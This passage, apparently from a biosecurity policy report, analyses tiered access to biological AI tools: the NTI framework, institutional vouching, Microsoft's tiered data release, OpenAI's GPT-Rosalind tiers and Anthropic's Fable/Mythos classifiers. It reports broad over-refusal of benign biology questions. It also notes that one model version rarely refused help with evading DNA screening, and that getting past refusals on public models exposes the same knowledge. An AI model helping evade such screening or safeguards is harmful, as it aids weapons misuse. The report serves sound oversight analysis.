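A tool may belong at a higher level if its developers trained it on new experimental data, if its designs differ greatly from anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism. Developers weigh these factors without fixed thresholds, so two of them could rate the same tool differently. A full assessment requires knowledge of how people make biological weapons, which most academic groups lack. Carter and Butchello refer these groups to a rubric by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

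Developers rate their own tools, and those who want to publish openly have a reason to rate them low. Jaime Yassif, who gave feedback on the framework, wrote a month after it appeared that NTI would next define a clear set of risk tiers. Until it does, developers' ratings are less precise than the table that relies on them.

### Why an API needs lighter checks

A developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses control of the model and any safeguards built into it. Carter and Butchello want licences for tools at levels 3 and 4 to forbid further sharing, preferably with a real signature instead of a click. But a licence is only a promise, and about 700 institutions still have not confirmed to UK Biobank that they deleted data as promised.

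With an API, the host can keep checking users after giving them access. It can ask for more proof of identity from anyone who uses the tool unusually heavily. If someone using a general-purpose tool asks for designs related to a high-risk pathogen, the host can withhold the answer until it knows why they want the designs.

APIs help many honest users too. Running a model from its weights takes programming skill and often expensive computers. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein-design developers, notes that web servers have brought such tools to more people by supplying the computing power. Google DeepMind offers its AlphaFold 3 model to anyone through a website, but lets only academic and other non-commercial users download the weights. Like the NTI table, this rule restricts the weights more tightly than online access, but it mostly protects Google's business, so a student can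 qualify for the weights when an experienced scientist at a drug company cannot.

Lighter checks make sense only if the host monitors use, and Carter and Butchello admit that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped. One reason, according to *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026), is that software can recognise a sequence that resembles a known pathogen but cannot reliably tell whether a new protein is dangerous. A host that can't judge the designs has to rely more on knowing who requested them. Yet under the NTI table, anyone may use a low-risk tool through an API without giving a name. Someone who loses one account could open another, or spread requests over ten accounts so that none shows heavy use. This is tolerable if the tool really is low-risk, but it leaves little protection if the developer has underrated the risk.

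### The checks on users

A host that gives everyone access does not check users. A host that requires each person to be an "identifiable, legitimate user" automatically confirms an email address or phone number and looks for an affiliation with a group that has a legitimate interest in biological AI. Users can show this with an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation. If the host has never heard of the institution, it can check whether the institution has a website.

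When users also need a reason to use the tool, the host verifies their identity more strictly, with a call or a government document. It then checks that they belong to the scientific community, for example through publications, conferences or their company's work. Users also complete training on preventing misuse, if a suitable course exists.

The strictest check also requires a documented project. The host looks at evidence of funding and of the institution's support or oversight, and may contact a colleague who knows about the user's plans. Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from those used by companies that sell synthetic DNA, which go further than this for their riskiest orders. They also say that a tool connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight than the table sets out.

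The names of these checks don't fully match their contents. A user who needs "a reason" to use the tool mainly has to prove identity and standing. A host that followed the list could admit a well-published virologist to a high-risk tool behind an API without asking what the work was for. Carter and Butchello call the list guidance, so a host is free to ask, and it should, because it can then compare the user's answer with how they later use the tool.

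### Two applicants for one tool

Two hypothetical researchers want to design a haemophilia treatment with the medium-risk tool that redesigns adeno-associated virus. Many patients have antibodies against the natural virus, and these can stop a gene therapy from working. One researcher is a professor at a large American university, and the other heads a laboratory that opened last year in Malawi.

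| Check | Professor at a large university | Head of a new laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Email or phone | university address, confirmed automatically | free webmail address, confirmed automatically |
| Affiliation | shown by the address | no website yet, so she sends registration papers and an explanation |
| Identity | passport or video call | passport or video call |
| Standing in science | dozens of publications | one conference talk and a written explanation |
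| Training, if available | online course | online course |

The API requires only the email and affiliation checks, so the professor could start within minutes. The head of the new laboratory also qualifies, but only after someone has read her papers and accepted them. If the host checks affiliation only with software that looks for university addresses, the software will reject her. To download the weights, both applicants must pass all five checks, and someone must again judge her standing.

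She might gain little from the weights anyway if her laboratory has no computer that can run them. For her, the API is both easier to get and more useful. This is a good answer to people who equate fairness with open release, provided she can afford the service. One project participant stressed that the service should be free or cheap for all legitimate users.

The difference between the applicants grows if the developer rates the tool high-risk. Access through the API would then require all five checks, and access to the weights would also require a documented project. The professor's university has a grants office and a biosafety committee, but the head of the new laboratory may be paying for the work herself and may have no colleague who could confirm her plans.

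Carter and Butchello acknowledge that common measures of legitimacy favour established, wealthy institutions over new or poor ones, particularly in the Global South. Several of the experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, rather than automated checks, to assess the evidence.

But flexible criteria weaken security, because an attacker can also write a reasonable explanation. This matters less when users reach the tool through an API, because the host can monitor how they use it. A host could approve new users based on an explanation and a video call, start them on a low daily limit, and raise it as they build up a record of ordinary use. It could ask for stronger evidence before sharing the model's weights. Hosts should also publish approval rates and waiting times by country, since otherwise nobody can tell whether their flexible criteria are working.

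### Evidence from interviews

Carter and Butchello began with six case studies, interviewing people who had set up or considered managed access to biological tools and data. They then interviewed 15 more people about an early version of the framework and discussed a full draft at an online workshop in September 2025.

This is a sensible way to find out what developers can manage, and it revealed practical problems that a theorist might miss, such as the lack of standard licences. But the project gathered expert judgement and did not measure how much misuse the checks would prevent, how many honest users they would turn away or how long they would take. It also did not test whether different developers give the same tool the same rating, which would be a fairly cheap experiment.

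The experts named in the paper as participants all work for organisations based in North America or Europe. This also matters for equity, because they may well understand the difficulties of a laboratory in Malawi but do not have to pass the checks from there.

### Institutions that vouch for their researchers

Under the NTI framework, the developer or a hosting platform does most of the checking, while Feldman and colleagues would give much of it to research institutions. They borrow the idea from "know your customer" rules, which require banks to identify customers and watch for suspicious transactions.

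A researcher applies through their own institution, which confirms their identity and role, evaluates the proposed use and vouches for them. The company or laboratory that hosts the tool keeps a list of institutions whose approval it accepts, and sets stricter conditions for riskier tools. For example, it might require an institution to have a biosafety committee. Both the host and the institution check applicants against government lists of sanctioned people and terrorist groups. Governments drew up most of these lists for other purposes, so a first-time attacker is unlikely to be on one.

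After admitting a researcher, the host screens the tool's outputs and looks for patterns of use that do not fit the declared purpose. For example, the system flags generated proteins that resemble influenza's. A reviewer lets the work continue if the user is developing an influenza vaccine, but investigates further if the user claimed to study mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Only a person can decide to suspend a user.

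The two proposals also differ on who is responsible for harm. Carter and Butchello leave decisions to the good faith of those who check users, and do not say who should answer for it if an approved user causes harm. Feldman and colleagues hold the institution responsible along with the user. A university that repeatedly vouched for people who misused a tool could lose access for all its staff. UK Biobank banned four hospitals after the listings of April 2026, which shows that this kind of penalty is realistic.

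Institutions know things about their researchers that a distant host can't find out, such as whether someone runs a vaccine project. However, their approval is not always reliable. For example, Cleveland State University's signing official approved all three of Bryan Pesta's requests for genetic data. The threat of a ban should make officials more careful, but it may make them too cautious. If a university approves an unusual project that goes wrong, everyone there may suffer, whereas refusing it harms only the researcher who asked.

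Feldman and colleagues let institutions sponsor outsiders, such as independent researchers and visiting scholars. This could help the head of the new laboratory if no host has put her institution on its list. But she would need a sponsor willing to answer for her conduct, and Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal as a sign of risk. That seems unfair, since a university may refuse simply because nobody there knows her or has time to supervise her.

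Feldman and colleagues would also have hosts share the names of banned users and institutions, so that a person who loses access to one tool can't move to another. Sharing names makes a ban a much stronger deterrent, but an innocent researcher flagged by one host could lose access to every tool at once. Such a list should not operate without an independent appeal, yet their proposal leaves appeals to each host.

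Some scientists may not want to give their names. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said researchers might fear funding cuts or intimidation if others learned what they were studying. A promise of confidentiality may not reassure a virologist who thinks their own government is the threat. An independent body could verify users and give the host only a code for each one, revealing the name if there was good evidence of misuse. The host could still monitor each account, but a leak of its logs would not directly identify anyone. Researchers would have to trust the independent body instead, and a court might be able to make it reveal their names.

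Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not apply to tools that people can download and run themselves. They also note that states can set up front institutions, and that a patient insider may misuse a tool slowly enough to escape notice. They expect the scheme to work mainly against lone attackers, and the NTI checks are probably also most useful against them.

### Small developers and the cost of checking

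Many biological AI tools come from university laboratories, which have no department for checking customers. In Carter and Butchello's case studies, smaller organisations worried about computing bills, legal fees and staff time, while people at American national laboratories were confident they had the computers, lawyers and procedures they needed. One small foundation avoids much of the work by sharing its data mostly with people it already knows, but this doesn't help strangers who need the data.

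Reviewing applicants need not take long. If 500 people apply to use a tool each year and a fifth of them need a 45-minute review, the reviews take 75 hours, or about two working weeks. The larger problem is finding someone to do the reviews year after year, when the student who built the tool may graduate and the grant may end.

PhysioNet's *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access* (2026) warned applicants of significant delays because of staffing changes in the research group that reviews applications. PhysioNet is an archive of medical research data and does not offer biological AI tools, but it does the kind of checking that developers of those tools would do under the NTI framework. Biohub is a larger organisation, but its *Request for Research Access*, a form for people who want to work with restricted keywords or sequences on its biological AI platform, also warns that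 approval may take up to 30 days.

Academics also get little credit for releasing tools under managed access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an essay by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, points out that committees took years to recognise open-source software as an achievement. Most would still not give the same credit for a tool released under managed access. A young scientist who follows the NTI framework could therefore pay to host a tool for years and get less recognition than a rival who simply put the weights online.

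Carter and Butchello suggest that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow suitable access procedures. This is probably their most useful recommendation, because it would make restricted release the cheaper choice for a laboratory whose tool needs a lot of computing power. They also propose shared platforms that would check users for many developers. A user would need approval once instead of once per tool, and decisions would be more consistent. But these platforms would be expensive, and one run by the US government might deter scientists in other countries.

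### Journals and the Microsoft release

Most scientific journals and many funders require authors to make their data and tools openly available. They have good reason, since other scientists need both to check a result. One group in the NTI case studies built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States. The group lets only federal agencies use the model's results, and has found very few journals that will publish the work on those terms.

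Carter and Butchello respond that hosts should treat peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access, including to the full model when necessary. This lets critics examine the work, but only if the host approves them. A host that belongs to the model's developers would have a conflict of interest, so it would be better for someone else to decide which critics get access.

Microsoft and its partners tried such an arrangement with a study published in Science in October 2025. The researchers tested the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders, and found that AI-redesigned versions of some harmful proteins could get past it. They kept this secret while suppliers improved their screening. They then had to decide how much to publish, since details that help other scientists improve the screening could also help someone evade it. Some of the government agencies and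 biosecurity experts they consulted urged full openness, while others urged restraint.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a compromise in which the paper is public, but the researchers sorted the data and code behind it into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. The non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) holds this material. Researchers who want access must state their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant work. Those it approves sign an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it.

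Committee review makes this stricter than most of the NTI checks, which suits material that is hazardous mainly because it reveals weaknesses in a safeguard. But approved users receive the data, so IBBIS has less control over what they do afterwards than an API host has. The promise of secrecy could also hinder science, because a researcher who found a mistake in the withheld data might struggle to publish a convincing correction without revealing some of it.

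The arrangement provides for the future better than many schemes. IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, which may happen as suppliers fix the weaknesses. Another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work indefinitely.

Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information, which makes it a useful precedent for other authors. Ordinary laboratories may be unable to do the same, because few have a large company's money or can spend months consulting governments. Microsoft published its account within days of the study, too early to know how many people would apply, how long they would wait or whether anyone would misuse the material.

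### CEPI's planned platform

CEPI, the vaccine funder, plans to build tiered access into its Pandemic Preparedness Engine from the start. The platform is to include AI agents that can plan and carry out many steps in developing a vaccine, from tracking a pathogen to preparing documents for regulators. Its users will include researchers, public health officials and vaccine manufacturers.

Carter and Olsen explain that the same access system will also protect patients' data, companies' designs and data covered by international sharing agreements. Using one system for both purposes should make the biosecurity checks cheaper, because people who need the full range of data will have to sign contracts with CEPI anyway. It could also cause delays unrelated to biosecurity, for example when a user has passed every safety check but the owner of one dataset objects to the terms.

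CEPI intends to go beyond access checks. It is working with RAND to identify ways someone could misuse the platform, and it may add an AI agent that monitors the whole system for signs of danger. An agent can carry out hundreds of steps after a single instruction, so checking the person who gave the instruction reveals little about what happens at each step.

CEPI's choice of tiered access is not independent evidence for the NTI framework. Sarah Carter co-wrote both plans, and the philanthropy Sentinel Bio paid for the NTI project and supports CEPI's biosecurity work. CEPI could still provide the first serious test of the approach, because it plans to serve users worldwide and aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Biohub warns its applicants that they may have to wait 30 days for approval. A wait that long would use up almost a third of CEPI's 100 days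 before a laboratory joining the work could start.

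## OpenAI's biology programmes: approval by organisation, tier and role

While CEPI builds its own platform, it also has access to a restricted model from GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of AI models for biological research. These models answer many questions that OpenAI's public models refuse, so OpenAI offers them only to organisations it has approved. Each organisation then decides which of its staff may use them, much as Feldman and colleagues want institutions to vouch for their own researchers.

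### From special access to two tiers

OpenAI first offered biologists special access to make up for safeguards it had tightened for everyone. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having High capability in biology, one level below the maximum in its rules on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI therefore switched on stronger safeguards, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims. The programme gave selected institutions more detailed answers to dual-use questions, though the models still blocked help with weapons. Only institutions with an existing service agreement could apply, and they had to request an application from their account representative.

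OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the preview went first to qualified business customers in the United States, and early users included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reported that using the model during the preview did not count against customers' credits.

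On 29 May OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives free access to developers of defensive tools, such as software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. It also opened GPT-Rosalind to selected US government bodies and allied partners working on public health and biodefence. A few days later it released an updated model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that eligible organisations worldwide could now apply. Organisations without a business account could use a workspace that OpenAI manages, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*. The preview ended on 11 September, and OpenAI began charging its published prices on 5 October.

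On 15 October, OpenAI introduced a free plan for university laboratories in the United States. On 30 October, it released GPT-6 Rosalind Research and published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), a safety document on the model. The release did not widen eligibility, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). By late 2026, OpenAI had divided GPT-Rosalind into two tiers, Research and Discovery, with different models and safeguards.

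### Trusted access to ordinary and specialist models

OpenAI runs a separate programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, for organisations that want to do biology with its mainline models, the general-purpose models also available to the public. Approval for this programme does not cover GPT-Rosalind. The table compares the conditions in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* with those in *Request access*, the GPT-Rosalind application form, which dates from the preview.

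| Condition | Trusted Access for Biology Research | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and authority | verifiable identity, affiliation and authority to apply | government ID check and basic business information |
| Purpose | biology research that fits the institution's mission | legitimate research with clear public benefit |
| Insider risk | regular access reviews, separation of duties, background checks where appropriate | controls on insider risk and misuse; access only for people with an approved need |
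| Responsible person | a named lead who watches for insider threats and oversees access | a designated individual accountable for safety and oversight |
| Notice of misuse | within 24 hours | no deadline on the form |

The contract that GPT-Rosalind customers sign may also require them to report misuse within 24 hours, the same deadline NIH sets. That is short enough to be useful if a thief is still using a stolen account, but the 24 hours begin only when the organisation suspects misuse.

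Checking that a purpose fits the institution's mission would catch an accounting firm that wanted to study viral proteins, but it would do little to sort good projects from bad ones at a vaccine institute, where almost any work on viruses fits. The insider-risk controls seem more useful there, because they address the hostile expert in a respectable laboratory whom the other criteria would admit. For the mainline programme, however, the applicant confirms these controls by ticking boxes. OpenAI may ask for documents, and a false answer is a breach of contract, so a careful institution has reason to answer truthfully, but someone who has set up a front company has much less to lose.

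Neither programme requires biosafety training for approval. OpenAI expects GPT-Rosalind customers to give their users "appropriate onboarding" and lets the customers decide what it covers. According to Infobae, customers must have a qualified person review the model's results before using them for experiments, publications or important decisions. This review might catch a dangerous mistake by an honest user, but a hostile user would not show the results to anyone.

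Applicants for free biodefence access write something closer to a grant proposal. They tell OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* who will do the work, when and where, what it would cost, and how they will make the results available. OpenAI gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing. This makes sense for epidemic-forecasting software, but a tool that detects disguised DNA orders may reveal how to disguise them, as the Microsoft study showed. The form has separate questions on biosecurity, and reviewers will sometimes have to choose between a plan with more sharing and a safer one.

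### One researcher's route to the model

Suppose an immunologist at a research institute wants to use GPT-6 Rosalind Research to help her plan experiments on how antibodies recognise a virus. The institute has a business agreement with OpenAI and pays for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the subscription does not give her access to the model.

The institute must first get approval as an organisation. A colleague with authority to represent it signs in, completes the verification and describes the research and its intended use. They don't have to run the institute's workspace, the shared area where its staff use ChatGPT. At a university, one department's approval doesn't cover another, even if both use the same email domain.

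OpenAI then uses the application to decide which tier the institute qualifies for. If it grants only Discovery, the immunologist cannot use the model she wants, and the institute needs another review to move up to Research.

After an organisation is approved for the Research tier, a verified owner or administrator must still accept the terms, acknowledge the prices and authorise activation for the correct organisation before the model becomes active.

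After activation, the institute invites the immunologist to the approved workspace. She still can't see the model after accepting, because workspace membership does not include access to it. The workspace owner must create a role with GPT-Rosalind switched on, assign the role to a group and add her to that group. The model stays off in the default role for everyone else. Administrators below the owner can edit some roles but cannot create or assign custom ones. GPT-6 Rosalind Research also starts with a two-week preview for administrators, during which it is off unless they enable it, even if the institute already had Research approval for the older model.

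Finally, access depends on the product. The immunologist cannot use the model in an ordinary chat, because OpenAI offers it only in Work and Codex, two other parts of its service. In Codex, she can install a plugin that connects to biological databases, but the plugin does not include the model. The institute needs separate approval to call the model from its own software through an API, and API approval for the older GPT-Rosalind model does not cover the new one. OpenAI's *Rosalind* product page still listed this separate review in early December 2026. The institute may use the API only for internal work, not to build a product that passes the model's answers to outsiders.

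Washington University in St. Louis went through an earlier version of this process. Its computing department, WashU IT, offered researchers GPT-Rosalind in a dedicated workspace, with instructions for getting started and guidance on responsible use.

OpenAI examines the institute and its stated purpose when it approves the organisation and assigns a tier. The later steps make sure that the right people get the right model and that someone has agreed to pay. The ID check in the preview application covered only the applicant, who may never use the model. OpenAI refers to Research approval for individual users as well as organisations, but its instructions let the workspace's owner choose the users. If the immunologist were dishonest but her employer trusted her, she would still pass all six gates.

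They do protect against misplaced permissions, as long as the owner understands how the roles combine. Setting a permission to Off in one role does not block it, and OpenAI warns that it "can still be granted by another role". Suppose the institute creates a role for visiting students with GPT-Rosalind set to Off, and a role for its virology group with it set to On. A visiting student who joins the virology group has both roles and can use the model.

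An owner could easily mistake "Off" for a ban and admit someone by accident. OpenAI advises owners to review every role that a user holds, directly or through a group, which becomes tedious when there are many users. A setting that overrode all the others, like the prohibited purposes in Byun and Li's scheme, would be a safer way to exclude people who must never have access.

### Safeguards in the two tiers

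Discovery is for everyday scientific work, such as reviewing papers, analysing data, writing code and planning experiments. Research is for what OpenAI calls frontier biological work. Research customers can choose between GPT-6 Rosalind Research and GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research. Discovery customers get the existing 5.5 model with different safeguards and stricter monitoring.

Applicants can't tell from OpenAI's help page which questions the Discovery safeguards block or how the monitoring is stricter. The immunologist's project involves planning experiments, which Discovery covers, but also immunity to a virus, which may count as frontier work. The published descriptions don't give her enough detail to know whether Discovery would be enough.

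More is known about the 5.5 model as OpenAI first released it in June, before it described the tiers. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relied on access controls as the main safeguard. It still trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon. Unlike with its widely available models, OpenAI did not use automated monitors to block unsafe answers as the model produced them.

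OpenAI instead looks for misuse after the model has responded. It uses automated classifiers, unusual behaviour by an account or organisation, information from the customer and, where available, specialist review. It compares the activity with the purpose it approved, which makes the stated purpose much more useful than an unchecked declaration. If it finds a problem, it can ask for an explanation, narrow the customer's access or revoke it. This approach lets an honest virologist work without a classifier interrupting her, but a dishonest user may get an answer before anyone reviews the request, and OpenAI cannot take that answer back by closing the account.

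How much OpenAI can see also depends on how the customer has set up the service. A drug company may want OpenAI to keep as little as possible about its unpublished compounds, but a reviewer would want a full record. OpenAI does not explain how it resolves this conflict for each kind of customer, so it is hard to judge how much protection the monitoring gives.

With GPT-6 Rosalind Research, the tiers came to differ from the public model in permissions rather than knowledge. Infobae reports that Rosalind Research has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship public model at the time, with no extra training. OpenAI changed only the limits on what the model answers and who may use it.

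A test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, which OpenAI created with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, shows the effect. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-6 Rosalind Research refused 9.4%. Astra answered 63.3% correctly and GPT-6 Rosalind Research 78.3%, taking each model's most frequent answer in 32 attempts. GPT-6 Rosalind Research was therefore right on about 86% of the questions it did not refuse (78.3 ÷ 90.6). If Astra had answered the additional 19.8% of questions it refused with the same accuracy, its score would have risen by about 17 points. The actual gap was 15 points, so refusals can explain all of it.

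The older 5.5 model refused only 1.8% of the questions, so a Research customer who moves to the newer model may get a more capable assistant that refuses more requests. This may be one reason to keep both available.

OpenAI has also trained Astra so that the company can make it more cautious for users flagged as potentially high-risk, according to OpenAI's safety overview of the model. This is much cheaper than the separate models that Wybitul considered. But the public model shares its weights with GPT-6 Rosalind Research, so it has the same dangerous knowledge, and anyone who gets round the refusals can reach that knowledge without applying for access.

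SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity organisation's tests of a later flagship model before its November release. An early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when OpenAI's separate biological classifiers were off. Every version with full safeguards refused these requests, so the classifiers provided a second defence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 launched without real-time blocking, so if its own refusals had a similar weakness, only the monitoring, which acts later, would have remained.

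### The Academic Plan

University laboratories in the United States can apply for free access to GPT-Rosalind through the Rosalind Academic Plan, which OpenAI announced in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. An approved laboratory gets up to 30 ChatGPT Business seats for up to 12 months, according to *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026). The seats also include OpenAI's standard commercial models. The first version of the plan doesn't include API access (Sina Finance, 2026), so laboratories can't use it to connect their own software to GPT-Rosalind.

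The principal investigator or another designated leader applies on the laboratory's behalf and controls who joins. This could save months for a professor whose university has no agreement with OpenAI, because the laboratory doesn't have to persuade the university to buy one. If the university already has a large institutional agreement, the laboratory has to go through the university's administrator instead.

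The plan does not automatically include the privacy and security arrangements that large customers get, so a laboratory that works with patients' records must check whether it may put them into the system. When the free year ends, a group that has built its daily work around the model will need to pay for seats or get the offer extended, and this may happen in the middle of a doctoral student's project.

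A laboratory outside the United States cannot use the plan, but it can apply as an organisation under a paid agreement, or to the biodefence programme if its project is defensive. The head of a new laboratory in Malawi might therefore qualify for GPT-Rosalind but be unable to pay for it, while a much richer laboratory at an American university gets it free.

### Reasons for a limited release and its critics

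OpenAI limits access mainly because its models' biological abilities are dual-use. It says the information it collects from applicants helps it tell credible, well-governed users from people without a legitimate scientific need. For the biodefence programme, it adds that people who build defences should have an advantage over attackers. This is the usual case for tiered access, and it is reasonable but incomplete.

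The conditions best suit large drug companies, which already have compliance departments, background checks and staff who review permissions. A start-up with four employees can make someone accountable for safety, but separating duties achieves little when the same two people do everything. OpenAI's managed workspace may relieve small customers of some security work, but it does not supply the governance procedures they lack. People who work independently have no clear route to GPT-Rosalind.

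Few researchers rejected by OpenAI seem to have complained publicly. This is weak evidence that rejections are rare or fair, because a start-up that failed a safety review has good reason not to publicise it. Criticism has come mostly from observers. In the Time article *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, Ostrovsky (2026) grouped GPT-Rosalind with other restricted releases from April 2026 and called the trend concerning.

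Outsiders probably lose less than the word "restricted" suggests. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was only slightly better than the ordinary GPT-5.5, scoring 27.5% against 25.1% in medicinal chemistry and 63.2% against 55.8% on practical laboratory problems. GPT-6 Rosalind Research improved much more on its predecessor, for example from 44.0% to 61.3% on tasks from working scientists. But it shares its weights with Astra, so outsiders should get similar help from Astra on any question Astra will answer. *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that anyone can also use the plugins that connect OpenAI's ordinary models to biological databases. The restriction may affect virologists every day, though cancer researchers may hardly notice it.

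Discovery customers' specialist model is the older 5.5, so they may get better results from a current public model for ordinary data analysis.

### Missing figures on decisions

OpenAI appears not to have published how many organisations have applied for GPT-Rosalind, how long they waited, or how many it has approved or suspended. Without these figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its review is a serious obstacle or a formality, or whether small laboratories fare worse than large companies. For much of the history of its genetic database, NIH has published the same kinds of figures, except waiting times, along with short accounts of individual violations.

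OpenAI has released some of this information for a less sensitive programme. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports more than 13,000 applications in the first wave, for up to 65,000 seats. OpenAI chose to fill the first 10,000 seats by lottery among eligible applicants. That programme is for scientists in general and is separate from approval for GPT-Rosalind, but it suggests that publishing totals is not very burdensome. Publishing GPT-Rosalind totals by country and type of organisation would not help an attacker much.

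An applicant who disagrees with a decision has few options. OpenAI tells institutional applicants to follow the instructions in the decision notice or contact support, and warns that a new submission does not guarantee approval. The biodefence programme receives too many proposals to give detailed feedback on those it rejects, but applicants may revise and resubmit. NIH's committees, by contrast, give a reason. Without one, a laboratory has to guess whether to fix its security, its purpose or its paperwork.

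The terms for the mainline programme also let OpenAI suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund. A company that suspects someone is designing a weapon must be able to act immediately. But OpenAI's public documents do not describe an independent appeal after the suspension, which would reduce safety very little and matter a great deal to a laboratory that lost access because a classifier wrongly flagged its vaccine work.

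Outside testing has focused on the models. SecureBio examined OpenAI's public flagship model, and the published results for GPT-Rosalind come from OpenAI. No outside group seems to have tested how OpenAI vets applicants. OpenAI could commission an outside group to submit applications using invented companies and borrowed affiliations, and count how many were approved. The group could also submit honest applications from small laboratories in several countries and count how many were rejected.

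## Anthropic's Fable and Mythos: one model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, offers one model in two versions. Claude Fable is available to the public and has strict safety classifiers. Claude Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for biology or computer security, and only vetted users can use it. The first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out on 9 June 2026, and Anthropic described them as "two configurations of a new large language model". By mid-November the company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which also share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

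Anthropic had already exempted some users from its models' classifiers in 2025. Those classifiers were among the protections meant to keep the models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as described in the company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). With Fable and Mythos, Anthropic has turned such exemptions into a separate product with its own name and application process.

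### What happens to a biology question

Suppose a patient asks Fable what a blood test result means, and a virologist asks it which part of a virus's surface a vaccine should target. Fable answers the patient, but a classifier stops the virologist's question and the system passes it to one of Anthropic's Opus models, which are less capable in biology. The user can see this fallback. If the virologist had approval to use Mythos for biology, its looser safeguards would probably let the question through.

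Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company blocks more than the dangerous questions. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. Someone with harmful aims can present their work as such research, so Anthropic blocks the whole dual-use area for general users. It also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless, to reduce the chance that a harmful one gets through.

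With this design, vetted users get each improvement at the same time as the public. But as with OpenAI's Astra, the public version has the same dangerous knowledge as the restricted one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to attempts to get past its safeguards, so the company also trains the model to decline dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

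### A block for everyone, then a narrower one

Fable 5's first months allow a rough comparison of uniform and tiered access. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions, including ones that were almost certainly harmless. It gave Mythos 5, the version with looser safeguards, only to a few partners working on defensive computer security, so biologists did not benefit. Anthropic knew the block would frustrate them, but waiting for better classifiers would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months.

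On 7 August Anthropic released a narrower classifier. Staff had rewritten the rules for what it should block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained it on new examples. Fable could now help with far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and biology lessons, and give doctors more support with clinical tasks. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

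Biologists had no tiered alternative until late that month, when Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the first life scientists had joined an access programme for Mythos.

Most of the benefit to patients, students and doctors therefore came from a better classifier, without identity checks, because the text of a question about a routine blood test usually shows that it is harmless. The better classifier helped virologists much less, because their questions are dual-use. This difference supports Wybitul's advice to ask for verification only where the company would otherwise refuse. It also suggests that a model's owner should improve its classifier first, so that fewer people need to apply for access.

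The comparison is limited because Anthropic has not reported how the first vetted biologists' work changed, and because it released new models a few days after announcing that those biologists had joined.

### What the 85% figure measures

Anthropic says the August revision reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing across its products. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported this figure as a cut in blocked questions.

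Anthropic described the result more narrowly in September, when its *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the classifiers fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine than they did at launch. The August wording covers every biology fallback, but the September wording leaves out professional research and harmful requests. Almost all of the improvement could therefore go to users such as medical students, with almost none for toxicologists.

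Neither version gives the rate at which the new classifier misses harmful requests. Anthropic says only that it checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The miss rate matters because a classifier could also reduce fallbacks by missing more harmful requests.

For example, suppose the old classifier stopped 10,000 requests a week, 100 of them harmful, and the new one stops 1,500. That is an 85% reduction whether the new classifier stops all 100 harmful requests and 1,400 others, or stops only 60 harmful requests and 1,440 others, letting 40 harmful requests through.

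Anthropic has reported both sides of this trade-off for computer security. In June it said that a new classifier stopped one known way around Fable's safeguards in more than 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. It could publish similar figures for biology, at least for broad groups of requests, without showing attackers which requests get through.

### What a fallback costs the user

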